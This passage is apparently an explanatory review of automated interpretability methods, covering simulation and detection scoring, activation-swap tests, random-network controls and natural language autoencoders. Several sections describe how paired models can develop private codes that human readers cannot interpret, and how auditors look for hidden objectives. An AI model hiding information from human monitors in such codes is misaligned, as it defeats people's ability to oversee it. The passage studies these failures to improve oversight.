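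*A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (tsogt, November 2026) argues that weaker models can interpret larger ones because the Platonic representation hypothesis is right. According to this hypothesis, networks trained on large and diverse datasets tend to converge on the same representations, or internal ways of encoding things. If so, a small model might already contain something close to the concepts that a larger model uses.

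The best evidence for this is *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether one language model can use another's activations. A model that reads "The capital of Germany is" normally answers "Berlin". The researchers took a different model's activations at the word "France", rotated and rescaled them, and put them in place of the first model's activations at "Germany". They counted the transfer as a success if the answer changed to "Paris". Across 20 pairs of models, the median success rate was 41%. It was only 55% when they used the first model's own activations for "France". Controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2%.

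Transfer from smaller models to larger ones also worked at least as well as the reverse. Within the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the success rate was 43 to 45% going up in size and 37 to 43% going down. When Cheng and colleagues transferred through an intermediate model, they kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of a direct transfer.

These results don't show that a weak model can check a strong one. The experiment used only facts that both models could recall, and the models had between 1.5 and 27 billion parameters. Someone checking a stronger model is likely to worry most about things that it can represent and the weaker one can't. The receiving model also used an activation to get from "France" to "Paris" without describing the activation in any statement that could be true or false.

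Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, calls the hypothesis itself somewhat controversial and mentions follow-up work arguing that it does not always hold. Mineault also writes that networks trained on smaller and less representative datasets have idiosyncratic flaws and blind spots. A model weak enough for people to trust could well be one of these networks.

OpenAI's labelling project gives older reasons for pessimism. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the explanations' scores fell sharply as the subject model got larger, while larger explainers improved them only slowly. The models that predicted activations from the labels also got better with size, so a weaker model would have been a worse judge. These 2023 results concern one-shot labels, and research agents may do better.

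Errors build up even if each step works well. If each check in a sequence of ten has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To reach 90%, each check would need to be about 99% reliable. The last model might still be trustworthy after a bad check, as in the chain of judges above. But in that example, whether the judge at the far end was completely reliable or completely unreliable made a difference of only one percentage point, so there would be little point in starting from a model that people trust. People could keep up their confidence by checking a sample of the verdicts at every step themselves, but then most of their trust in the final model would come from the samples.

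### Where the checking could stop

If longer chains and circles don't help, the checking has to end at something other than another opaque network's verdict. The main candidates are:

- The network's own behaviour. An explanation can predict when a neuron will fire or what will happen when researchers ablate it, and they can run the network to find out.
- A human sample. People can check some of the explanations themselves and estimate how many of the rest are right.
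- A known answer. Researchers can build a network whose workings they already know and see whether the explainer discovers them.
- A small program. If an explanation is precise enough, a program that people can read and understand may be able to verify it.
- Agreement. Several methods that are unlikely to make the same mistakes may arrive at the same explanation.
- A track record. The explainer may have been right in most past cases where people could establish the truth.

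Agreement between methods can easily become circular if the methods share blind spots, and so can a track record if a similar network judged which past explanations were right. The other ways to stop the regress also require trust, such as trust that the people checking a sample are competent, or that a network researchers built for a test resembles one that a company uses.

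## Scoring explanations by prediction and intervention

The commonest way to stop the regress is to use an explanation to predict something about the subject model, then run the subject model and see whether the prediction comes true. If a neuron's label is "Colorado", it should fire on a passage about Denver and stay quiet on a soup recipe. An ordinary program can read the activation on each passage, so nobody has to rely on another network's opinion of the label. (Researchers test verbalizers differently, by rebuilding activations from the prose.)

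Most versions of the test still use a judge to work out what an explanation like "Colorado" implies for thousands of passages, but researchers check its guesses against the real activations. A poor judge will usually make a good explanation look worse than it is, but it would have trouble making a bad one look good, at least if the test passages are hard enough.

### Predicting activations

The OpenAI team behind the 2023 labelling project used a method called *simulation scoring*, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. It works like this:

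1. The explainer writes a label for a neuron.
2. Another model, the simulator, reads the label and a new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. It never sees the real activations.
3. A program runs the subject model on the same text and records the real activations.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

If *s*ᵢ is the predicted activation on token *i*, *a*ᵢ is the real one, and *s̄* and *ā* are their averages, the score is

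Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*a*ᵢ − *ā*) / √(Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² · Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)²)

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so if the real activations are 1, 2 and 3, predictions of 10, 20 and 30 get a perfect score.

Neurons fire so rarely that a random sample of text may contain hardly any firings. The team therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random texts and the texts that made the neuron fire most. Even on this mixture, the average score for neurons in one layer of GPT-2 XL was only 0.147. The team also worried that a label might help the simulator in a way people couldn't understand, like a code between the two models. To check, they asked people to compare labels, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

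Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler test, *detection scoring*, in which a judge reads an explanation and a few passages and predicts which passages make the feature fire. For a feature that supposedly responds to American football positions, the judge should pick a sentence about a tight end and reject one about the months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In a related test, *fuzzing*, the judge sees passages with certain words marked and predicts whether those are the words on which the feature fires.

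In a 2024 post about these methods, EleutherAI describes a detection test with 50 passages on which a feature fires, spread evenly from its weakest to its strongest activations, and 20 random passages on which it doesn't. Because the groups differ in size, the score is the *balanced accuracy*, the average of the judge's accuracy on each group. A judge that guesses at random scores about 50%. EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. The cheaper scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so the two can easily differ for a particular feature.

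### Writing new texts

A judge can also use an explanation to write new texts that should make the neuron fire. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC, which compares the average activation on these texts with the average on unrelated ones:

(average on texts written to fit − average on unrelated texts) / standard deviation of the activations

A score of 2 means that the texts written from the explanation raised the activation by two standard deviations.

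The paper introducing MAIA, the early research agent for image models, used a more competitive version of this test. It compared explanations of each neuron from MAIA, an older method and people. GPT-4 turned each explanation into 14 image prompts, seven meant to make the neuron fire and seven unrelated to it. For each explanation, a separate copy of GPT-4 then chose from all 42 prompts the seven that should activate the neuron most and the seven that should activate it least. An explanation therefore had to make good predictions about images based on the other explanations as well as its own.

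These tests can miss what the explanation leaves out. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation mentions only "stop", a judge might write only sentences with "don't stop". All of them would make the feature fire, but they wouldn't show that it also fires after "won't" or that it doesn't fire on "stop" in "stop sign".

### Changing the neuron's activation

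None of these tests shows that a neuron's activation makes any difference to what the model does. OpenAI's *ablation score* comes closer. Researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. They then do the same with the neuron's average activation in place of the predictions. The score is

1 − (average change with predicted activations) / (average change with the average activation)

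The intervention score is 1 if the predicted activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 if they work no better than the average activation. Computing it took too much compute for wide use, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's labels by swapping activations between prompts. Suppose a neuron's label is "years". The model reads "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers give the neuron the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the model relies on this neuron to represent the year, it should now answer 2001. The researchers did this with groups of neurons, choosing those whose labels for the relevant concept had the highest scores. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen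 ones. Neurons chosen because they fired on the right words had far more, so the layers did contain neurons that mattered, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones. (Causal scrubbing, described below, extends this kind of swap to explanations of whole circuits.)

Paulo and colleagues tested explanations of a feature's effect on the output. They steer the model with the feature, have it write some text, and measure how much more likely a judge finds the explanation after reading that text than after reading what the model writes normally. If *z* is the explanation, the score is

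average of log *p*(*z* | steered text) − average of log *p*(*z* | normal text)

One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation but has no simple explanation in terms of its inputs. Its detection score was only 0.6, not much better than guessing.

### Tests on Qwen's neurons

The methods above date from 2023 and 2024, when the explainers were far weaker. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues applied similar tests to neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model from the ablation experiment described earlier. AI research agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. A judge then used the descriptions for three main tasks:

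- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted a neuron's activation on each token, in the range where the neuron fires strongly. Putting these predictions back into the model recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
- It wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

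The 73% is a share of the damage that could be restored, so the share of total damage restored is smaller if some damage was unrecoverable. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the model's prediction error by 10 units, of which 8 are restorable. Recovering 73% of those 8 would remove about 5.8 units of the added error and leave about 4.2.

This is better evidence than a correlation because it depends on how the model uses the activations. A simulator can still score well if it is wrong about activations that barely affect the output, but mistakes about important ones lower its score a lot. The result covers only strong firings, though. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which partly justifies this focus.

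The third result is impressive in a different way, because an explainer that had merely summarised the strongest examples in the corpus would have had trouble beating them. The number of attempts the judge had matters, though, since a model that writes hundreds of texts and keeps the best one may succeed partly through trial and error. The test also requires only one text that beats the corpus examples, so a description of the Colorado neuron that never mentioned its rare "Tornado" mode could still pass with a passage about Denver.

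The choice of model may also have helped. inneratom-ai found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective on the tokens that the model sends them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead, so the sorting produced much of the apparent selectivity. inneratom-ai has not yet checked the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the sorting depends much less on the token's identity.

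### When firings are rare

An accuracy of 95% sounds as if someone could search a large collection of text with these descriptions and trust most of the results. They might not be able to, because most neurons stay quiet on most text. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Out of a million passages:

- The neuron fires on 1,000, and the judge flags 950 of them.
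- The neuron stays quiet on 999,000, and the judge wrongly flags 49,950 of them.

The judge flags 50,900 passages in total, of which 950, or under 1.9%, are real firings. The description is still informative, since a flagged passage is almost 19 times as likely as a random passage to be a real firing. But someone who read the flagged passages would see more than 50 false alarms for every real firing.

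This example doesn't show that the reported 95% is wrong, or that fewer than 2% of the judge's detections in the study were correct. It shows that we can't work out how a description would do on ordinary text from the accuracy alone. Suppose the test gave equal weight to firings and random passages. A judge could then reach 95% in several ways, with very different results for a neuron that fires on one passage in 1,000:

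| Real firings that the judge flags | Quiet passages that the judge flags | Flagged passages that are real firings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 91% | 1% | 8.3% |
| 90.1% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 90% | 0% | 100% |

A useful evaluation therefore reports the judge's false-alarm rate, measured on enough quiet passages to estimate it well. If the judge makes no mistakes on 20 quiet passages, its false-alarm rate could still be 5%, because a judge with that rate has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

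The judge's results also depend on how often the neuron fires. If we counted weaker activations as firings, so that the neuron fired on 3% of passages, the judge in the original example would be right on 37% of the passages it flagged. In a test on ordinary text, without balancing the two groups, a judge that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate for the neuron that fires on one passage in 1,000.

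False alarms can also come from a judge applying a good description carelessly. Someone studying one neuron may not mind them much, since they can look up its real activations. False alarms are a bigger problem for someone who wants to predict what the neuron will do on new text from the description alone.

### Labels that are too broad

Random passages are also easy to reject, even with an explanation that is too broad. Describing the Colorado neuron as "states in the American West" would be wrong, but it might score about as well as "Colorado" because most random passages don't mention Utah or Nevada either. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, credit Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

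Huang and colleagues explain how such labels get high scores. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI computed the score from ten texts, five that made the neuron fire most and five random ones. If a share *n* of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the random texts does is

1 − (1 − *n*)⁵

If *n* is one in 1,000, the chance of including "2001" is about 0.5%, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score even though it is wrong about one of the two years. Using 20 random texts would raise the chance to only 2%, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000.

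Huang and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes directly. They took 300 labels with scores of at least 0.8, from the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons, and had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that each label covered. The neurons fired on 64% of these. In the other direction, the labels covered only half of the strings on which the neurons fired. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 labels, the ones with higher scores were no more accurate: the correlation was −0.1. (They all had high scores to begin with, which makes it harder to see a relationship.)

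Those figures describe GPT-4's labels for a 2019 model, so they aren't a good estimate of how often today's research agents make mistakes. But "2001" would be just as rare in random text even with a better explainer.

Vague wording makes the problem worse. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's dataset contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. A judge has to pick one interpretation to make its predictions, and a person who reads the label later may pick a different one.

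Paulo and colleagues found that showing the explainer examples from a feature's whole range, rather than only the strongest ones, can produce labels that are too broad to mean much.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also run the whole procedure on a network that has nothing interesting to explain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on normal Pythia models and on versions with random parameters, had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features from each SAE, and scored the explanations with detection and fuzzing.

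In many cases, the random networks' features scored about as well as the trained networks' features. The smallest random models did relatively badly, but the gap narrowed as the models got larger. The test could still produce low scores. When the researchers gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that the same word looked different every time it appeared, the scores dropped to about the level of guessing.

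Explanations of the random networks could be accurate. One feature fired on the word "papers", and its label identified that word and described it as often referring to academic or court documents. A random network can easily have such a feature, because it receives the same numbers every time "papers" appears and scrambles them in the same way. The label makes correct predictions, but the network hasn't learned anything about documents. Other labels were worse. One feature's top examples all contained the token "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, but its label described people or entities with authority over something.

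To tell the two kinds of network apart, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, its *entropy* is

−Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

A feature's entropy is zero if it fires only on "papers" and high if it fires equally on many different words. In trained networks, average entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and good scores. In random networks, features with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations. We would expect this if only the trained networks had learned concepts that cover many different words.

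Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions shown. The analysis had tested many places in the brain without correcting for chance matches. Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

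A result like the 73% that Tigges and colleagues report would be harder to get from a random network. Such a network already predicts text very badly, so ablating one of its neurons does no meaningful damage that a simulator could repair.

### The John neuron's missing "John"

The automated description of Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron leaves out the name that the neuron adds, a gap that even the damage test does not close. If someone improved the description until it listed every kind of text on which the neuron fires, a judge could use it to sort passages and write new ones without knowing what the neuron contributes.

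It could also repair the damage from ablation. The judge supplies only a number, and the subject model still multiplies it by the neuron's fixed list. The list adds "John" whether or not the description mentions that effect. So the 73% is evidence that the descriptions are right about when neurons fire and how strongly. They may also be right about what the neurons contribute, but this test would not catch mistakes there.

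The neuron's output is also easy to misread. The neuron acts through negative activations, so it adds the reverse of its fixed list. Someone who read the list but forgot the sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron pushes the model away from "John".

EleutherAI describes a feature that fired on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. The explainer could not explain the feature until its input included the tokens that the feature made more likely, such as "her", "she" and "herself". A detection test would still be a poor test of the correct explanation, "this feature promotes gendered pronouns", because the judge would have to work out where the subject model was about to write one.

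### Harder tests and repeated revision

One fix is to test explanations on passages that don't activate the feature but are hard to tell apart from those that do. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for such passages by finding sentences similar to the activating ones. For the Colorado neuron, sentences about Utah would show that "states in the American West" is too broad. They found that this kind of test exposed biases in existing methods. They also split explanations into components, which lets an explainer describe a feature with several meanings without using a vague phrase to cover them all.

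An explainer can also look for its own mistakes. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2023 project, reports that scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing the neuron's activations on them. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) takes this further with research agents, whose explanations of hard-to-interpret features gave 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than current methods. One feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers turned out to fire on tokens expressing conceptual parallelism. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that agents also produced better explanations than one-shot labelling, both on Gemma 2 models and on transformers trained to have few connections.

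Revision can also produce explanations that only look better. If each of the 45 rewordings that Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tried on one feature had an independent 2% chance of beating the original by luck, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98⁴⁵, or about 60%. The dead salmon study had the same problem. Researchers can guard against it by letting the agent revise any number of times on one set of texts, then scoring the final version on held-out texts. They can also score a random network's features or mismatched descriptions in the same way, to see how much of the score comes from the test being easy.

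Explanations of a neuron's output need a separate test, because new texts don't check them. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both what makes them fire and what they add. These neurons were generally better at spotting harmful text than a search for keywords or similar passages, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually beat them. The neurons also steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results are evidence about both the neurons' inputs and their outputs, and they are harder to get with a description that merely sounds right.

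Someone still has to choose the texts for these tests. testingthewaters suggests asking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, and wants tests on system prompts and on "glitch tokens", rare tokens that make models behave strangely. An agent might come up with such texts, but a description that omits a neuron's rare trigger can pass every test here if none of the texts include that trigger.

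## Rebuilding a network's internal state from its description

A verbalizer's paragraph is harder to test by prediction than a neuron's label, because it describes one activation at one token and so implies little about other passages. Researchers can instead test whether the paragraph contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

EleutherAI had already tried to rebuild activations from labels for SAE features. A judge read the labels and predicted which features were active in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Running the model on these rebuilt activations almost completely destroyed its performance. The judge correctly rejected about 90% of inactive features, but only about 50 of the dictionary's 131,000 features were active at a time, so the other 10% produced about 13,000 false positives.

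Anthropic's verbalizers come from *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which don't use a dictionary. An NLA consists of two models that learn together to translate activations into prose and back.

### From numbers to prose and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through some restricted form. In an NLA, everything has to pass through a short English text:

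1. The subject model reads a passage, and a program records its activation at one token in a middle or late layer.
2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt, and writes four or five short snippets about it.
3. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the subject model without its later layers, reads only those snippets and produces a list of numbers.
4. A program measures the distance between these numbers and the original activation.

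If *h* is the activation, *V* the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, training tries to minimise the loss

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.40 and the reconstructor's error is 0.12, the FVE is 0.70.

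The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's open-model NLAs, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that gave the best reconstructions.

This doesn't work from scratch, because a model that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it. So the researchers begin with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" there. Then they train the verbalizer to produce Claude's answers from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from those answers. Claude is given only the text, so its answers are guesses about the subject model. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this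 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs of three Claude models.

### Why reconstruction looks like proof

The reconstructor sees neither the activation nor the passage that produced it. If it closely reproduces the activation, the information must have come from the description, since a vague or irrelevant paragraph would leave it guessing the average. The final comparison also needs no judge, so it looks like a good place to stop the regress. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, explains that researchers can't directly check whether a description is accurate, so they consider it good if it produces an accurate reconstruction.

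Descriptions became more informative during training. Judges who read them got better at answering questions about the input and the model's behaviour, though some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

But a description can carry information without being true, and the objective doesn't even require it to be readable. In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without the warm start, the verbalizer's output became garbled while the FVE rose.

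Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying a state from describing what it does. They imagine a verbalizer writing that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to rebuild the state. If so, deleting the second claim would not change the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the reconstruction.

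Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general version of this. Let *σ* be any reversible way of rewriting texts, such as swapping "Colorado" and "Utah" wherever they occur. Apply *σ* to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading. The new reconstruction is

*R*(*σ*⁻¹(*σ*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

which is the same as before. The FVE can't change, but a person who reads the new descriptions will now think that the model is processing Utah. So no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees that readers will understand the words in the way the reconstructor does.

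Anthropic's researchers guarded against such codes by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from the way it wrote after the warm start. They also tested for them by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor probably relied on ordinary meaning rather than exact wording.

Codes can still develop, at least in small systems. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes, where the correct content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. Dingeto then substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the original pair's descriptions. The new reconstructor relied much less on the false wording but still used the true claims, which suggests that the false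 wording was a private convention between the original two models. Denamganaï ran a similar check on two of Anthropic's NLAs and found signs of a private convention in the one for Gemma-3-12B but not the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Confabulation

An NLA's plain-English descriptions can also include fabricated claims. For a passage on Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check them against the text. The text supported claims about the general theme more often than claims about specifics. For Opus 4.6, Zhang and Turner (2026) quote the share of supported claims as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

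Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes rather than relying on single claims. They give more weight to a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens, because recurring claims were more often true. They also check statements about the text against the text itself, and corroborate important findings with other methods.

These rules come from claims about the input, which anyone can check. Auditors care most about claims about the model's own processing, such as whether it is treating a conversation as a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their results don't cover these claims. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to corroborate works best when people need it least. Researchers can verify a hypothesis about ordinary behaviour in other ways, but when they look for a hidden objective in a commercial model, they have no correct answer to compare with.

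A verbalizer could also produce a true statement about something that isn't in the activation. It is a full language model, so if an activation encodes "4 × 7", it could calculate and output 28 even if the subject model hadn't computed the product.

The problem is worse in the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of these NLAs' claims. Some of these claims may still be true of the activation, because a correct statement about what the model expects next may have no support in the text so far. But many are invented. One passage gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer's description correctly identified the topic as someone's real name, but gave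 that name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

Yet a judge who saw only one of these descriptions and ten possible continuations picked the right one at least 96% of the time. Someone who knows that a text is about a singer's real name can easily reject nine unrelated continuations without knowing the name.

Denamganaï tested readers on harder choices. For each of about 190 conversations, a model wrote a short true account and then made false versions by changing one or two claims. Judges had to rank the true account above the false ones, and were scored on a scale where 0% matched a baseline with shuffled evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. Judges who read the NLA's description scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, while judges who read the conversation scored 92 to 100%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation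 came from, with scores of 58 to 74% for Qwen.

In a further experiment, Denamganaï asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and checked by running the model again without the hint. A simple classifier could find this information in the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. This is only one fact about how a model reached an answer, but an auditor can't get this kind of fact by reading the conversation.

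### Changing a rabbit to a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions have anything to do with what the subject model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the next line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers then:

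1. rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese";
2. ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other;
3. added the difference to the subject model's activation at the line break, and let it finish the couplet.

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme when the researchers completely replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. Haiku 3.5 did, with an NLA trained at a different layer.

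An edit that contains the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". The researchers therefore tried a second case, in which the system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced an edit that made odd answers more common, although the new wording mentioned no particular answer.

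Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think a weaker interpretation also fits. The edit may work like an added instruction that even numbers are penalised. If so, it shows that the state affects the answer, but not that the state is a belief.

The edits are better evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a change in activation that has roughly the expected effect. But someone could write both descriptions by hand, without using the verbalizer, and compute a difference in the same way. So a successful edit doesn't show that the rest of the original description was true. The rabbit description also quoted a poem that didn't exist.

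### Starting from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested how much reconstruction depends on the descriptions being true. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code, using 20,000 documents rather than 100,000, and changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

In the mildest version, they ended every description with the Roman senator Cato's line "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The verbalizer learned to repeat this, but reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps out of about 780. They then asked Claude to include a love of Carthage in its descriptions, which produced phrases like "Carthage's legendary merchant networks" in an account of a list of shops. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage.

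This is encouraging, since it means the verbalizer doesn't just repeat whatever Claude said. A simple explanation, though, is that descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a remark that is the same for every activation wastes space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

False statements that vary with the text don't have this disadvantage. In the third version, Zhang and Turner told Claude to make every statement false. For a passage about a Latin American textile workshop, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Zhang and Turner ran this NLA and a normal one on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

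| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false descriptions ended up almost as good at reconstruction as the normal version, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training made its claims very slightly more plausible, but it made the normal version's claims much less plausible.

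One possible reason is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true statements. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which covers the last token, matters far more for reconstruction than the others. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on Claude's final paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

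The false claims may instead be informative because they follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages when describing texts about Latin American crafts, a reconstructor can learn that a mention of a Portuguese village indicates such a text. A person reading the description would have no way to know this.

Other experiments support both explanations. Dingeto changed individual claims in descriptions from Anthropic's Qwen NLA and found that only about 2% of the specific claims detectably affected the reconstruction. This is a lower bound because the test often misses claims that matter, but it fits the idea that the reconstruction depends mostly on the general gist. But in an informal experiment with an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations at once lowered the FVE by 0.22, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.07. About 90%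 of the original details were false. Changing one invented name may have little effect if several other details still suggest the same thing.

Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and Zhang and Turner used less data than Anthropic. Claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA were true far more often than those from any of Zhang and Turner's NLAs, so we shouldn't assume that 92% of what the Opus 4.6 NLA writes is implausible. But Opus 4.6 had the lower FVE of the two models, at 0.61, so a higher FVE doesn't explain why its NLA was more accurate.

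It is less clear whether training generally makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved in their Claude models. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as the FVE rose.

### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues argue that the standard reward also overlooks some useful information. For example, an activation might be equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that rules out north and south is informative, but it doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess, because east and west average to zero, just as all four directions did. In their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, the reconstructor gets a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the verbalizer earns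 its reward when the description helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, a description that rules out north is now useful.

Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness and reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims, though they were still the majority. The share fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B.

A more direct approach is to reward the verbalizer for getting facts right. In the informal experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, a program checked which names and numbers in a description occurred in the original text and added the result to the reward. The share found in the text rose from 12% to 42% with almost no change in FVE, which suggests that the false details weren't necessary for good reconstruction. However, this check covers only facts about the input. Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from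 the source text would bias descriptions away from what the activation alone can reveal.

Dingeto changed the subject model instead, training it so that simple classifiers could read chosen facts from its activations. In a small model, Pythia-160M, an independent classifier could then tell true claims about those facts from false ones quite reliably. But a newly trained verbalizer still stated the facts correctly less than half the time. Developers would also have to choose in advance which facts to make readable.

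### Scores that the explainer was trained on

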